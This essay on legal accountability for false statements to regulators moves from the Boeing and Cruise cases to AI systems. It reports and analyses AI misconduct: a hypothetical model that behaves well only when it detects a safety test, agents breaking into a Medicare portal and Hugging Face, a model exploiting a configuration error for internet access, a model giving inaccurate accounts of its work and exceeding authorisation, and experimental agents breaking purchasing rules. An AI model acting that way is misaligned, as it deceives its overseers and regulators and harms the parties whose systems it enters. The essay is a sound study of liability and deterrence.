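Paul Cassell, the lawyer for other families, said they cared more about making Boeing answerable to people who fly than about the money on offer, according to WTTW News' *Justice Department Reaches Deal to Allow Boeing to Avoid Prosecution* (2025). Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, objected that the company's executives would also avoid accountability. Yamat's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court* reports that Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law in the Ethiopian crash, said there would be no meaningful accountability without a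 trial.

The families disagree partly about what punishment is for. A family that supported the deal could reasonably want guaranteed compensation and an end to years of litigation. Njoroge argues for something closer to retribution and wants to find out what happened. None of these reasons depends on whether a trial would deter other companies, and a trial of Boeing would not have put any executive at risk of prison.

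### Dismissal and appeal

On 6 November 2025 O'Connor dismissed the case at the Department's request. He agreed with the families that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", and he criticized the lack of an independent monitor. But he concluded that he couldn't refuse the request just because he disagreed with prosecutors about the public interest. He found that they had not acted in bad faith and had given real reasons for their decision.

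Even if the judge had refused to dismiss the charge, little might have changed, because the Department had already signed the NPA, which bound it not to prosecute Boeing whatever he decided. The families foresaw this problem and asked for a special prosecutor, a request listed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order*. Sack (2025), a defence lawyer, concludes in *Boeing DPA Drama Comes To A Close* that prosecutors have enormous discretion in company cases and that judges can review very little of it. He also sees victims gaining influence. They do get more attention, but it is hard to see their influence in the outcome here.

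The families asked a federal appeal court to step in. In the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), decided on 31 March, three judges unanimously turned them down on each of their arguments:

1. The families' objection to the 2021 settlement no longer mattered, because Boeing's breach had released the Department from that agreement.
2. The Department had consulted the families properly about the 2025 deal, in a video call two weeks before signing it.
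3. The law on victims' rights gave the court no power to decide whether dropping the charge was in the public interest.

The first ruling is the hardest to defend as fair. O'Connor had already found that the Department broke the law in 2021 by negotiating the DPA without consulting the families. When they sought a remedy in 2023, the appeal court told them it was too early. Cassell, who is the families' lawyer, complains in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that the same court has now told them it is too late, and the dates support him. Under the court's reasoning, a company can end a challenge to its settlement by breaching the settlement. The families argued in a further petition that the ruling creates a loophole (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*).

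The court refused to rehear the case on 22 May 2026 and issued an amended opinion with the same result. Curley (2026) reports that the court again said it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal. Its decision took formal effect on 18 June. The U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, was last updated on 24 July and lists no later filing, such as an appeal to the Supreme Court.

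Prosecutors can still refile the charge if Boeing breaks the NPA, which runs until at least May 2027. Otherwise, civil lawsuits are the remaining chance to learn what Boeing's leaders knew. Subsidiaries of the airline Norwegian say that Boeing misled them about the MAX's safety. In August 2026 they asked a judge in Washington state to order a former Boeing executive to testify under oath. They believe he knows what information reached the company's top leaders while it was developing the aircraft, according to Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case*.

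## Who answers in law when an AI system misleads a regulator

Dozens of people at Volkswagen knew about the defeat device, and Boeing's case depended on what two pilots had understood. With an AI system, a company can send its regulator a false submission without anyone at the company knowing it is false. Who is legally responsible for a false submission depends on where the falsehood started. People may lie about an AI product, staff may submit a false statement that an AI system wrote, or the system may deceive both its developer and the regulator.

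Section 1001, the American false-statement law, applies only to someone who knew the statement was untrue. An AI system's involvement can affect whether anybody knew, but it has little effect on whether the statement is false or material.

### When people lie about an AI product

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi owned by a company called Cruise in San Francisco. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its detection system failed to register that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

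Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator for vehicle safety. On a video call the next morning, employees described the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but technical problems stopped that part from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging, although the report had to cover what happened after the impact. Cruise gave the agency the full video the same day but never corrected the report, even when it filed another one ten days after the crash.

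Prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. In November 2024 the company admitted the charge in a three-year deferred prosecution agreement and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise also had to set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year.

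Prosecutors could bring this charge even though the taxi failed to detect the woman, because employees had a video of the dragging when they filed the report. Existing law can handle such a case because employees had the guilty knowledge and the courts could attribute it to the company. The department announced no charges against individuals, but it credited Cruise for ensuring that the employees identified as responsible no longer worked there.

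Even if the regulator were certain to discover the omission, the $500,000 fine would deter only a lie worth less than that to the company, and a robotaxi firm could easily lose more from a short suspension of its service.

### When staff submit a false statement that an AI wrote

Suppose a drug maker's safety officer asks an AI system to summarise 4,000 reports of side effects, and she sends the regulator a summary that leaves out 12 cases of liver failure. The statement is false and material, but she is guilty under section 1001 only if she knew it was false. She would be guilty if she noticed the missing cases and sent the summary anyway, but not if she carelessly trusted it.

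Willful blindness lies between these extremes. It requires that she believed there was a high probability that the summary was false and deliberately avoided finding out. Most people who use AI systems at work know that the output sometimes contains made-up facts, but that general awareness falls well short of believing that this particular summary was very likely wrong. Forgetting to check it is also not deliberate avoidance.

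In *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, Perrier (2025) argues that AI could make willful blindness easier to prove. If a company could have discovered the truth with a quick, inexpensive query, its failure to run one starts to look deliberate. This would help most where the company's own rules required the check and somebody chose to skip it, and less where nobody thought of it.

The company might escape liability too. Whoever filed the liver reports knew about the 12 cases, the safety officer knew about the submission, and neither knew about both. American courts haven't settled whether prosecutors can combine what the two knew to show that the company knew about both.

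A civil rule could require more of the executive. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose that people who publish AI-written text be required to take reasonable steps to verify it. They are writing about defamation, but the duty would suit regulatory filings at least as well, because the company usually holds the underlying records. They expect the duty to weaken if some systems become reliable enough for a reasonable person to trust unchecked.

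### When the system deceives its developer too

Suppose an AI developer tests whether its new model will help people build weapons. The model detects that it is in a test and refuses, though it would help in ordinary use. The developer reports to the regulator that the risk is low. This resembles Volkswagen's fraud, except that no engineer programmed the model to behave differently in tests and no supervisor approved it.

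The report is false and highly material, but the people who wrote it believed it, so none of them can be guilty of a knowing lie. The company is not guilty either, because federal courts base a company's knowledge on what its employees know, and no employee knew the report was false. Combining what different employees knew doesn't change this, because even their combined knowledge didn't include the truth.

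Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, argued in a post for Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that an algorithm is not an employee and has no mental state that the law recognises. This leaves nothing to attribute to the company, even when the company's behaviour looks as purposeful from the outside as that of one run by people. He warned that this gives companies a reason to automate too early, because they risk prosecution for what their staff knowingly do but not for what their software does.

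The British approach has the same weakness. Courts there have traditionally looked for a guilty person who counts as the company's "directing mind and will". *Algorithmic Criminal Liability in Greenwashing* (2025) points out that prosecutors may find no such person if an AI system produced the misleading claim on its own.

Prosecutors can't easily charge the AI system itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) uses the legal scholar Hallevy's division of crimes into those that require knowledge, those that require only negligence and those that require no guilty state of mind. It is fairly simple to say that a self-driving car broke the speed limit, which is a crime of the last kind, but much harder to say that a machine knew a statement was false.

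In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan observes that for two thousand years non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to companies and Hindu idols, have acted through human officeholders whom the authorities could question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder. She concludes that making AI systems legal persons would not solve the problem of finding someone to enforce the law against.

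The company is innocent only until its staff learn that the model deceived them. After that, anyone who repeats the old assurance to the regulator is lying in the same way as Cruise's employees. Silence is a harder case, because a person who says nothing may not have made a false statement.

### The OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

A 2026 incident in Australia shows how an AI agent's act and people's later decisions raise separate questions. In June, OpenAI assigned research on medical spending to an internal AI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. This account comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost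 100 pages of official emails and text messages that a minister released in November.

OpenAI later told Services Australia, which runs the site, that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

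This was a break-in rather than a deception, because the agent did not tell a regulator anything false, but it raises the same problem of intent. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* notes that Australian law prohibits computer intrusions and that a government taskforce would consider whether anyone had committed an offence. OpenAI says its models did things it had not intended. If so, a prosecutor who had to prove intent would struggle to find a person who had it.

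The company might instead be held responsible under "systems intentionality", an idea from Australian company law. A court could attribute an automated process to a company if senior people authorised the system that produced it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests applying this idea to AI developers but accepts that doing so would require changes to civil and criminal law. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's managers presumably authorised an agent that looks up health statistics, but a court would still have to decide whether breaking into a server was part of that system or a departure from it.

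The delay in reporting was a human decision. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, at an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff there did not see the message for almost 36 hours.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had looked for technical contacts because they treated the breach as a technical matter. He apologised and said OpenAI would now notify people at once, even if it had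 only partial information.

So from August at the latest, people knew about the breach and chose when to disclose it. Prosecutors could have looked for an ordinary lie if those people had assured the government that nothing had happened, but the government instead got a late email. The delay was unlawful only if something required OpenAI to report sooner, and in October the government was still only considering a compulsory reporting scheme for AI-related security incidents. A September briefing for the responsible minister had said that the breach had no regulatory implications.

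The inquiry doesn't appear to have published final findings on either the break-in or the delay by late November 2026. The documents released that month concern the government's handling as much as OpenAI's. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email, and a Services Australia official planned to ask OpenAI not to make the breach public without mutual agreement.

Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day, as much as Cruise's entire fine, on searching its records for similar incidents. A heavy penalty for each incident, with no reduction for reporting it, would give the next company a reason not to search, which is Arlen and Kraakman's self-policing problem.

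### What the new AI laws penalise

Three recent laws deal directly with what AI developers tell the authorities. The California and New York laws cover "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The main penalties in both laws apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Law | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
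| California's SB 53 | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Make no such statement; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Large developers |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Do not intentionally or negligently give the European Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Providers of general-purpose models |

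The two American laws go further than section 1001 by covering statements that are honest but careless. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), excuses a developer only if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The bill text published by the New York State Senate has the same exception. Either law could therefore reach a large developer that files an AI-written summary about catastrophic risk without checking it.

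Neither would apply to a developer whose model had misled it despite thorough testing, because the developer's statement would be honest and reasonable. California's legislators added the exception while considering the bill and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

Both laws require a developer to report a model that uses deceptive techniques against it to evade its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. In California, the deadline runs from the developer's discovery, so no report is due while the deception goes undetected. A developer that learns more after filing a report "may" amend it, but neither law expressly requires it to.

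The Medicare breach would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident under either law. It killed or injured nobody and fell far short of the $1 billion in damage that qualifies as catastrophic. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that the agent was trying to deceive OpenAI, either. If those laws had applied in Australia, OpenAI could have taken the same 29 days.

These provisions expose executives to little personal liability. Neither SB 53 nor New York's rules on statements, reporting and penalties contain an officer certification requirement or a penalty for individuals. Article 101 fines the provider of the model. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The final version requires them only to name contacts who can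 answer the state's questions.

The earlier version of New York's RAISE Act barred only misleading statements that a developer "knowingly" made, according to The National Law Review, while the final version also covers careless ones. But legislators cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports. A first fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of any large developer's revenue. False information in the state's registration filing can cost a further $1,000 a day, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

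Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It has similar requirements and adds independent safety audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers outside auditors too, along with internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), so a company that ignores it breaks no law.

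### Making the company pay without proof of knowledge

The simplest way to close the gap is strict liability, under which a company pays for any materially false submission, whatever its staff knew. Suppose, for example, that there is a 5% chance that a developer's safety report is false because the model hid a dangerous ability. Extra testing would cost $3 million and reduce that chance to 1%. The regulator eventually discovers half of all false reports.

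If the law punishes only knowing lies, the extra testing saves the developer nothing in penalties. It could even leave the developer worse off, because staff who run the tests may learn something they then have to disclose. Under strict liability with a $1 million fine, the $3 million of testing lowers the expected penalty by only $20,000 (four percentage points, times one half, times $1 million). The fine would have to exceed $150 million before the testing saved the developer money. Strict liability would therefore achieve little with penalties the size of California's or New York's.

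If the fine is $150 million, a developer that does the testing would still pay an average of $750,000 for deceptions it could not detect. That seems tolerable. The bigger danger is that a developer that later discovers its model has misled it would have a reason to stay silent, because confessing would guarantee the $150 million fine and the regulator might never find out. A strict rule would therefore need a large discount for prompt correction, as Arlen and Kraakman propose for companies that report themselves.

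Companies might also respond by writing reports too vague to be false, much as Sooy's participants hid bad news in the fine print. A regulator could limit this by asking for specific test results instead of general assurances.

The penalty would almost certainly have to be civil. Criminal law traditionally resists strict liability for fraud, as *Algorithmic Criminal Liability in Greenwashing* notes, because calling someone a fraudster implies that they meant to deceive.

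Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced a softer version in 2023. Their bill would have removed the need to prove a guilty state of mind when AI is involved in breaking securities law, unless the person responsible had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Ayres and Balkin cite the bill as similar to their own approach, which judges the use of AI by objective standards. These compare conduct with what a reasonable person would do, regardless of what the defendant actually thought.

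Courts often require proof of guilty knowledge to protect people's liberty and to avoid frightening them out of lawful speech. One argument is that these reasons don't apply to an AI program, which has no liberty to protect and isn't silenced by fear of liability. On this view, the law should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, and should require the people who design, maintain and use it to take reasonable care.

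This works well for the drug maker's summary, because a reasonable company checks a document before sending it to a regulator. It is less convincing as a complete answer, because the people who sign a safety report can still be frightened into saying less, even if the program can't. Ayres and Balkin also say that nobody should get a lighter duty by using an AI agent in place of a human one, but their rule would sometimes impose a heavier duty. If an employee makes an honest mistake in a report, the company has not knowingly lied, but if an AI system makes the same mistake, the company could be liable for carelessness. The heavier duty may be justified, since a company can use one faulty system for thousands of filings, but it needs a separate argument.

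Objective standards also fail to resolve the hardest case, in which the best available tests would not have exposed the model's deception. A reasonable developer would have missed it too, so the developer owes nothing. Of the rules discussed here, only strict liability would make the developer pay, which gives it a reason to develop better tests than its competitors use.

### Treating the system's information as the company's

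Diamantis would keep the requirement of guilty knowledge but let courts look for it in more places. In his 2019 post, he proposed that when an algorithm does an employee's job, courts should treat the company as having the state of mind it would have had if employees had behaved the same way. His argument in *The Extended Corporate Mind* rests on a philosophical theory that a person's mind includes outside aids, such as a calculator, that do part of the thinking. Under his later, more practical proposal in *Employed Algorithms*, a company would "employ" an algorithm if it had substantial control over it and gained substantial benefits from it. The company would then be liable for harm the algorithm did, as if a human employee had done it.

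Suppose an AI system that compiles a company's safety data leaves out failed tests so that the product wins approval. If an employee had done that, the company would be guilty, because he acted within his job and for the company's benefit. Diamantis would also hold the company guilty when the system does it, without having to claim that the system has a mind. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) takes a similar approach, listing factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose.

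The analogy weakens when the system works against the company. The attribution rule may not cover an employee who deceives his employer purely for his own ends, because it requires him to act at least partly for the company's benefit. A model that conceals an ability so that its developer won't remove it looks more like that employee. The developer could also argue that it lacked substantial control over a system that was evading its tests. If that argument succeeded, the developer would escape liability for its most dangerous systems.

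Perrier tries to measure what a company knows through its systems. Each method of finding a fact gets the score

S = (1 − e) / (1 + t/τ),

where t is the time the method takes, τ is a reference time suited to the case and e is the chance that the answer is wrong. The company counts as knowing the fact if its best method scores above a threshold, which depends on the stakes and the legal standard.

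In the drug maker's case, suppose an AI query about liver failures takes one minute and the reference time is an hour. The search has a 5% chance of missing the documents, the model has a 10% chance of misstating them, and the final check has a 2% chance of failing. If these errors are independent, the overall chance of error, e, is about 16% and the score is 0.82. A flawless search by hand that takes 160 hours scores only 0.006. With a threshold of 0.8, the company legally knows about the liver failures if it has the AI system, but not if it would have to search by hand.

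But the score falls as the system becomes less reliable. If the model misstates the documents 30% of the time, the score drops to 0.64 and the company no longer counts as knowing about the liver failures. A company could therefore benefit from running a bad system, so Perrier treats the failure to validate a system as a fault in itself. The measure also does little to address deceptive models, because a system that hides the truth gives wrong answers when staff ask it.

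Any rule based on what an AI system "knew" would also raise problems of evidence. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but Perrier warns that it is often unclear whether this text influences what the model then does, so it may be weaker evidence for a prosecutor than it appears.

### Making an executive sign

All these proposals act on the company and leave the state with no individual to prosecute. The law could provide one by requiring an officer to certify the company's statements to the regulator and giving that officer a duty to investigate. Nobody has isolated the effect of the certification rule in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so the case for certification rests on how it would change what prosecutors must prove.

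An executive who certifies a report to a regulator should describe what she did to check it. She might state that staff ran a specified set of tests on the final version of the model, that outside testers had access to it, and that she had read the objections of employees who disagreed with the report. Certifying only that the report is true adds little. Volkswagen's representatives vouched only for what the company believed, and an executive misled by an AI model could honestly do the same.

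If the model then turns out to be dangerous, prosecutors need to show only that she signed knowing that the tests had never taken place or that she had never read the objections. They don't have to show that she knew what the model was hiding. Emails and witnesses can prove these facts about human conduct. A knowingly false certificate to a federal agency would already fall under section 1001.

An executive who did everything on the list and was still deceived would face no punishment. Certification therefore answers Buell's objection that a manager who knew nothing of a fraud doesn't deserve prison for it, unlike a version of the responsible corporate officer doctrine for AI. For the same reason, certification can't deter deceptions that the listed tests fail to expose. The list would have to change as models improve, and companies would have a strong interest in keeping it short. Scapegoating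 is also a risk if a company gives the job of signing to someone too junior to delay a product launch.

A certificate could include a promise to correct the report within a fixed time if the company learns that it was wrong. The executive who signs it would then have a personal reason to disclose errors, which would have been useful in August 2026. If she broke the promise, she could be guilty of a false statement only if she never meant to keep it when she signed, so a legislature would need to make failure to correct the report a separate offence.

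### Insurance and audits

Compulsory insurance would ensure there is money to pay for the harm when a misled regulator approves a dangerous system. It could also encourage care. In the worked example with the $150 million fine, an insurer that set its premium at the developer's expected penalty would charge $3.75 million without the extra testing and $750,000 with it. But the insurer would have to know how likely the model is to deceive its developer, which the developer itself could not work out. An insurer that can't tell has to charge careful and careless companies the same, and insurance then weakens the fine, much as it did for Volkswagen's former executives.

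Audits make the regulator less dependent on what the company believes, and they don't require anyone to prove a state of mind. If an outside auditor raised the chance of discovering a false report from 50% to 80%, the fine needed to justify the developer's $3 million of testing would fall from $150 million to about $94 million. New York has set up a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help the state review developers' safety frameworks, The Paypers reports.

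An auditor who repeats the developer's tests can be deceived in the same way, and one chosen and paid by the developer may not look very hard. An audit of an AI system would need tests that the model can't distinguish from normal use, just as it took road tests to expose Volkswagen's software.

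## Whether penalties can deter an AI system

When an AI system misleads a regulator and nobody at the company knew, the state could try to punish the system itself. Legal scholars have proposed this since at least 2010, and it would give prosecutors a defendant in cases where they otherwise have none. But it would prevent further deception only if a penalty can deter software. Deterrence requires four things of its target:

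1. It foresees the penalty and connects it with what it is about to do.
2. It is averse to the penalty.
3. It still exists when the penalty falls.
4. It can change its conduct in response.

A manager tempted to lie normally meets all four conditions. Current AI systems can meet the first and fourth, but there is little reason to think they meet the second or third.

Language models can predict how threats affect people because they learn a lot about crime and punishment from their training text. *Law in Silico* (2025) used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to simulate residents of several countries. The simulated rates of theft, assault and prostitution fell as the residents expected more severe punishment. This shows that the model can predict how people respond to punishment, but it isn't evidence that a threat would change the model's own behavior.

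A bigger problem is that an AI agent may not be averse to penalties. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison sentence could deter them. Damage to their reputation may not matter to them either. A developer can give an agent a goal such as making money for its user, and a fine on the user then counts against that goal, but the user is still the one who loses the money.

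It is also unclear what would have to still exist when a penalty is imposed for the threat of it to deter an AI system. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and a copy may stop running when its task ends. A case as slow as Volkswagen's would still be in court long after an AI developer had replaced the model. If the court punished the latest version instead, that version might share little with the one that lied.

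Changing an AI system's conduct is easy, because a developer can retrain the system and a user can often redirect it with a sentence of instructions. Deterrence requires that the prospect of a penalty also change its conduct.

### How AI agents responded to a fine

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested this on twelve language models. Each played a purchasing assistant in a company's chat system and had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. An environmental regulation required the supplier to have a certificate, which only two of the five had. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved the company $2,400.

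Some versions of the instructions mentioned no penalty. Others described a $2,400 fine with an "unlikely" audit, a $4,800 fine with a "possible" one, or a $7,200 fine with a "likely" one. Under the basic economic condition, the $2,400 fine cannot deter, because even certain detection would only cancel the saving. The $7,200 fine deters if the chance of detection is above one in three.

Okamoto and colleagues also varied the wording of the regulation. It was either a command that the company use certified suppliers, a neutral statement that a regulation covered such purchases, or a statement that compliance was optional. They ran each combination 25 times. The table shows how often five of the models chose a certified supplier.

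| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Neutral, no fine | Neutral, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |

Mentioning a small fine lowered these models' compliance or left it unchanged. Simple deterrence theory can't explain this, since a small expected penalty should deter at least as well as none. Okamoto and colleagues compare it to a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. With a large fine, Gemini's compliance returned to 100% when the regulation was a command, but was only 18% when the instructions called compliance optional.

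News of enforcement had a stronger effect. With a small fine and neutral wording, Grok's compliance rose from 8% to 92% when the instructions said that a peer had been fined, and Gemini's rose from 12% to 80%. Compliance barely changed in GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model. News that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance, though the drop was statistically significant in only two models.

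These results look like deterrence, but the company would have paid the fine, not the agents. The agents treated the fine as a cost to the company, much as a purchasing clerk considers an employer's money. This is useful to a regulator because it suggests that a penalty on the company can influence what its software does, even if the software has nothing of its own to lose.

The company can also cancel a penalty's effect. When the instructions included a board policy that put cost first, five of the models chose a certified supplier at most 4% of the time, whatever the fine. Coffee's middle managers were under the same kind of pressure. Deadlines were just as damaging. With a small fine and neutral wording, no model complied more than 9% of the time when the employee said the purchase was urgent. Adding an instruction to obey the law regardless of what the user asked restored full compliance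 in only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash.

The experiment has several limits. With 25 runs, a single percentage can easily be off by ten points. The size of the fine and the chance of an audit rose together, so the results can't show which mattered. Ten of the twelve models were ones that companies can download and adapt, rather than the most capable systems available.

The agents were also breaking a purchasing rule rather than deceiving a regulator. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the agent's stated reasoning mentioned the regulation, so an auditor who read that reasoning would have caught most of the violations. An agent trying to mislead a regulator might not leave such a record.

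A penalty on the agents' own score had less effect. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), AI agents played a game in which players contribute tokens to a group and, in one version, can punish each other. When people play, the option to punish raises final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. Among the AI agents, contributions fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model. The agents may have given no weight to losing tokens, or may not have predicted that other players would punish them.

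### Arguments over punishing the system

In 2015 a program called Random Darknet Shopper, part of an art project shown in Switzerland, had $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on an online marketplace. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The police later returned the program and everything it had bought except the drugs. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, use the case to ask what the law should do when software commits what would be a crime and no person is to blame.

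They accept that AI systems of the time would probably not respond to punishment. They argue for punishing AI because of how it would affect people. If a court ordered a system destroyed, its developer or owner would lose the income from it, so others would take more care over what they built. A conviction might also give victims some satisfaction.

Abbott and Sarch presumed that punishing one AI system would not deter others, because nobody designs AI systems to be sensitive to criminal penalties. Okamoto and colleagues' experiment with news of a peer's fine suggests that their presumption is no longer quite right, at least when the fine is on a company.

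*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) reports a survey whose participants wanted to punish automated agents for legal offences but did not think this would achieve deterrence or retribution. They were also unwilling to let the agents own assets, which the agents would need to pay a fine.

This is part of a broader objection that punishing an AI system would be pointless, because punishment normally makes the offender worse off and it is debatable whether software can be worse off. Abbott and Sarch discuss one view that anything with functions, even a plant, can be harmed when those functions fail, and another that only a being with beliefs and desires has interests that count. They suggest that a court might convict an AI system without punishing it, and pass its sentence to people who had accepted responsibility for the system. But if people are punished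 anyway, convicting the software adds little deterrence.

Punishing the system could also shield its developer. Suppose a model earns its developer $10 million a month, and it gains the developer another $100 million by deceiving a regulator. If a court orders the model's deletion two months before its replacement is due, the developer loses about $20 million in earnings but keeps the $100 million. The deception would be profitable even if detection were certain. The developer could also blame the model and present its deletion as proof that the culprit had been dealt with.

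Abbott and Sarch ultimately oppose punishing AI. Courts would have to treat software as a legal person and invent a guilty mind for it, and they worry that giving AI legal duties would gradually lead to legal rights, as happened with companies. They prefer giving new duties to a designated human, backed by civil liability.

### An agent that counts the cost

Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) argue in *‘Hard AI Crime’* that AI can be deterred even if it can't be blamed. They propose a system of penalties, separate from criminal law, for agents that calculate the expected value of each action and choose the action with the highest value. They argue that two objections to the economic theory of crime don't apply to such agents: that people are often irrational, and that people have rights that deterrence shouldn't override.

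In one example, a trading agent can manipulate a market for a gain of 10 units or trade lawfully for 2. Manipulation has a 20% chance of being detected, in which case the agent would lose 2 units through damage to its reputation. The expected value of manipulation is 9.6 units, so the agent manipulates the market. An additional penalty on detection would have to exceed 38 units to reverse that choice, since 20% of 38 is 7.6, the difference in expected value between the two options.

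A penalty can deter an AI agent only if someone has built the agent to count the penalty against an action. A developer who can do that may also be able to build an agent that obeys the law, which Abbott and Sarch suggest could be more effective. They note that this is easier for a clear rule, such as stopping at a red light, than for one with unspecified exceptions for emergencies. A penalty doesn't remove that difficulty, because the agent must still recognise which actions would be penalised.

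Language models also don't behave much like Nerantzi and Sartor's agent. With a small fine, Grok complied 100% of the time when the regulation was worded as a command and 8% when it was worded neutrally, although the saving and the fine were the same. An agent that only compared expected costs would have had much less reason to change its choice. The theory may fit specialised trading software better.

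A research project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law combines the two positions. It treats AI agents as actors that the law can deter through a built-in compliance mechanism but can't justly punish. Only people could be punished, for failing to install the mechanism or for delegating carelessly. On this view, the law can deter the software only if it first deters developers from leaving the mechanism out.

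### Retraining and withdrawal

Developers already respond to misconduct by their models, but mostly through correction and incapacitation, neither of which requires the model to foresee a penalty or mind it. They correct a model by retraining it, which means scoring its behaviour and adjusting the model so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Retraining is meant to change the model's tendency to misbehave, whereas a speeding fine gives a driver a reason to slow down even if he still wants to speed. Withdrawing a model incapacitates it, because a model that nobody can run can't deceive anyone.

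OpenAI used both on GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

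OpenAI cancelled the release but kept the underlying model for future versions. It plans to find the cause of the problems and retrain the model by rewarding correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Retraining may be difficult because the faults came with an improvement. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI found it hard to encourage this while keeping the model within its permitted limits.

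Correction depends on detection, as deterrence does. Penalising the deception that a developer detects can also teach a system to conceal the rest.

### Who bore the cost in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It did so partly because of the break-in and partly because it had early evidence that a forthcoming model might have dangerous hacking abilities.

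OpenAI said the tighter security had caused significant costs and delays, but the report gives no total. The expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers. If that computing would otherwise cost $100 million, a competitor that skips the monitoring would save about $20 million.

OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October after tightening security and blocking internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

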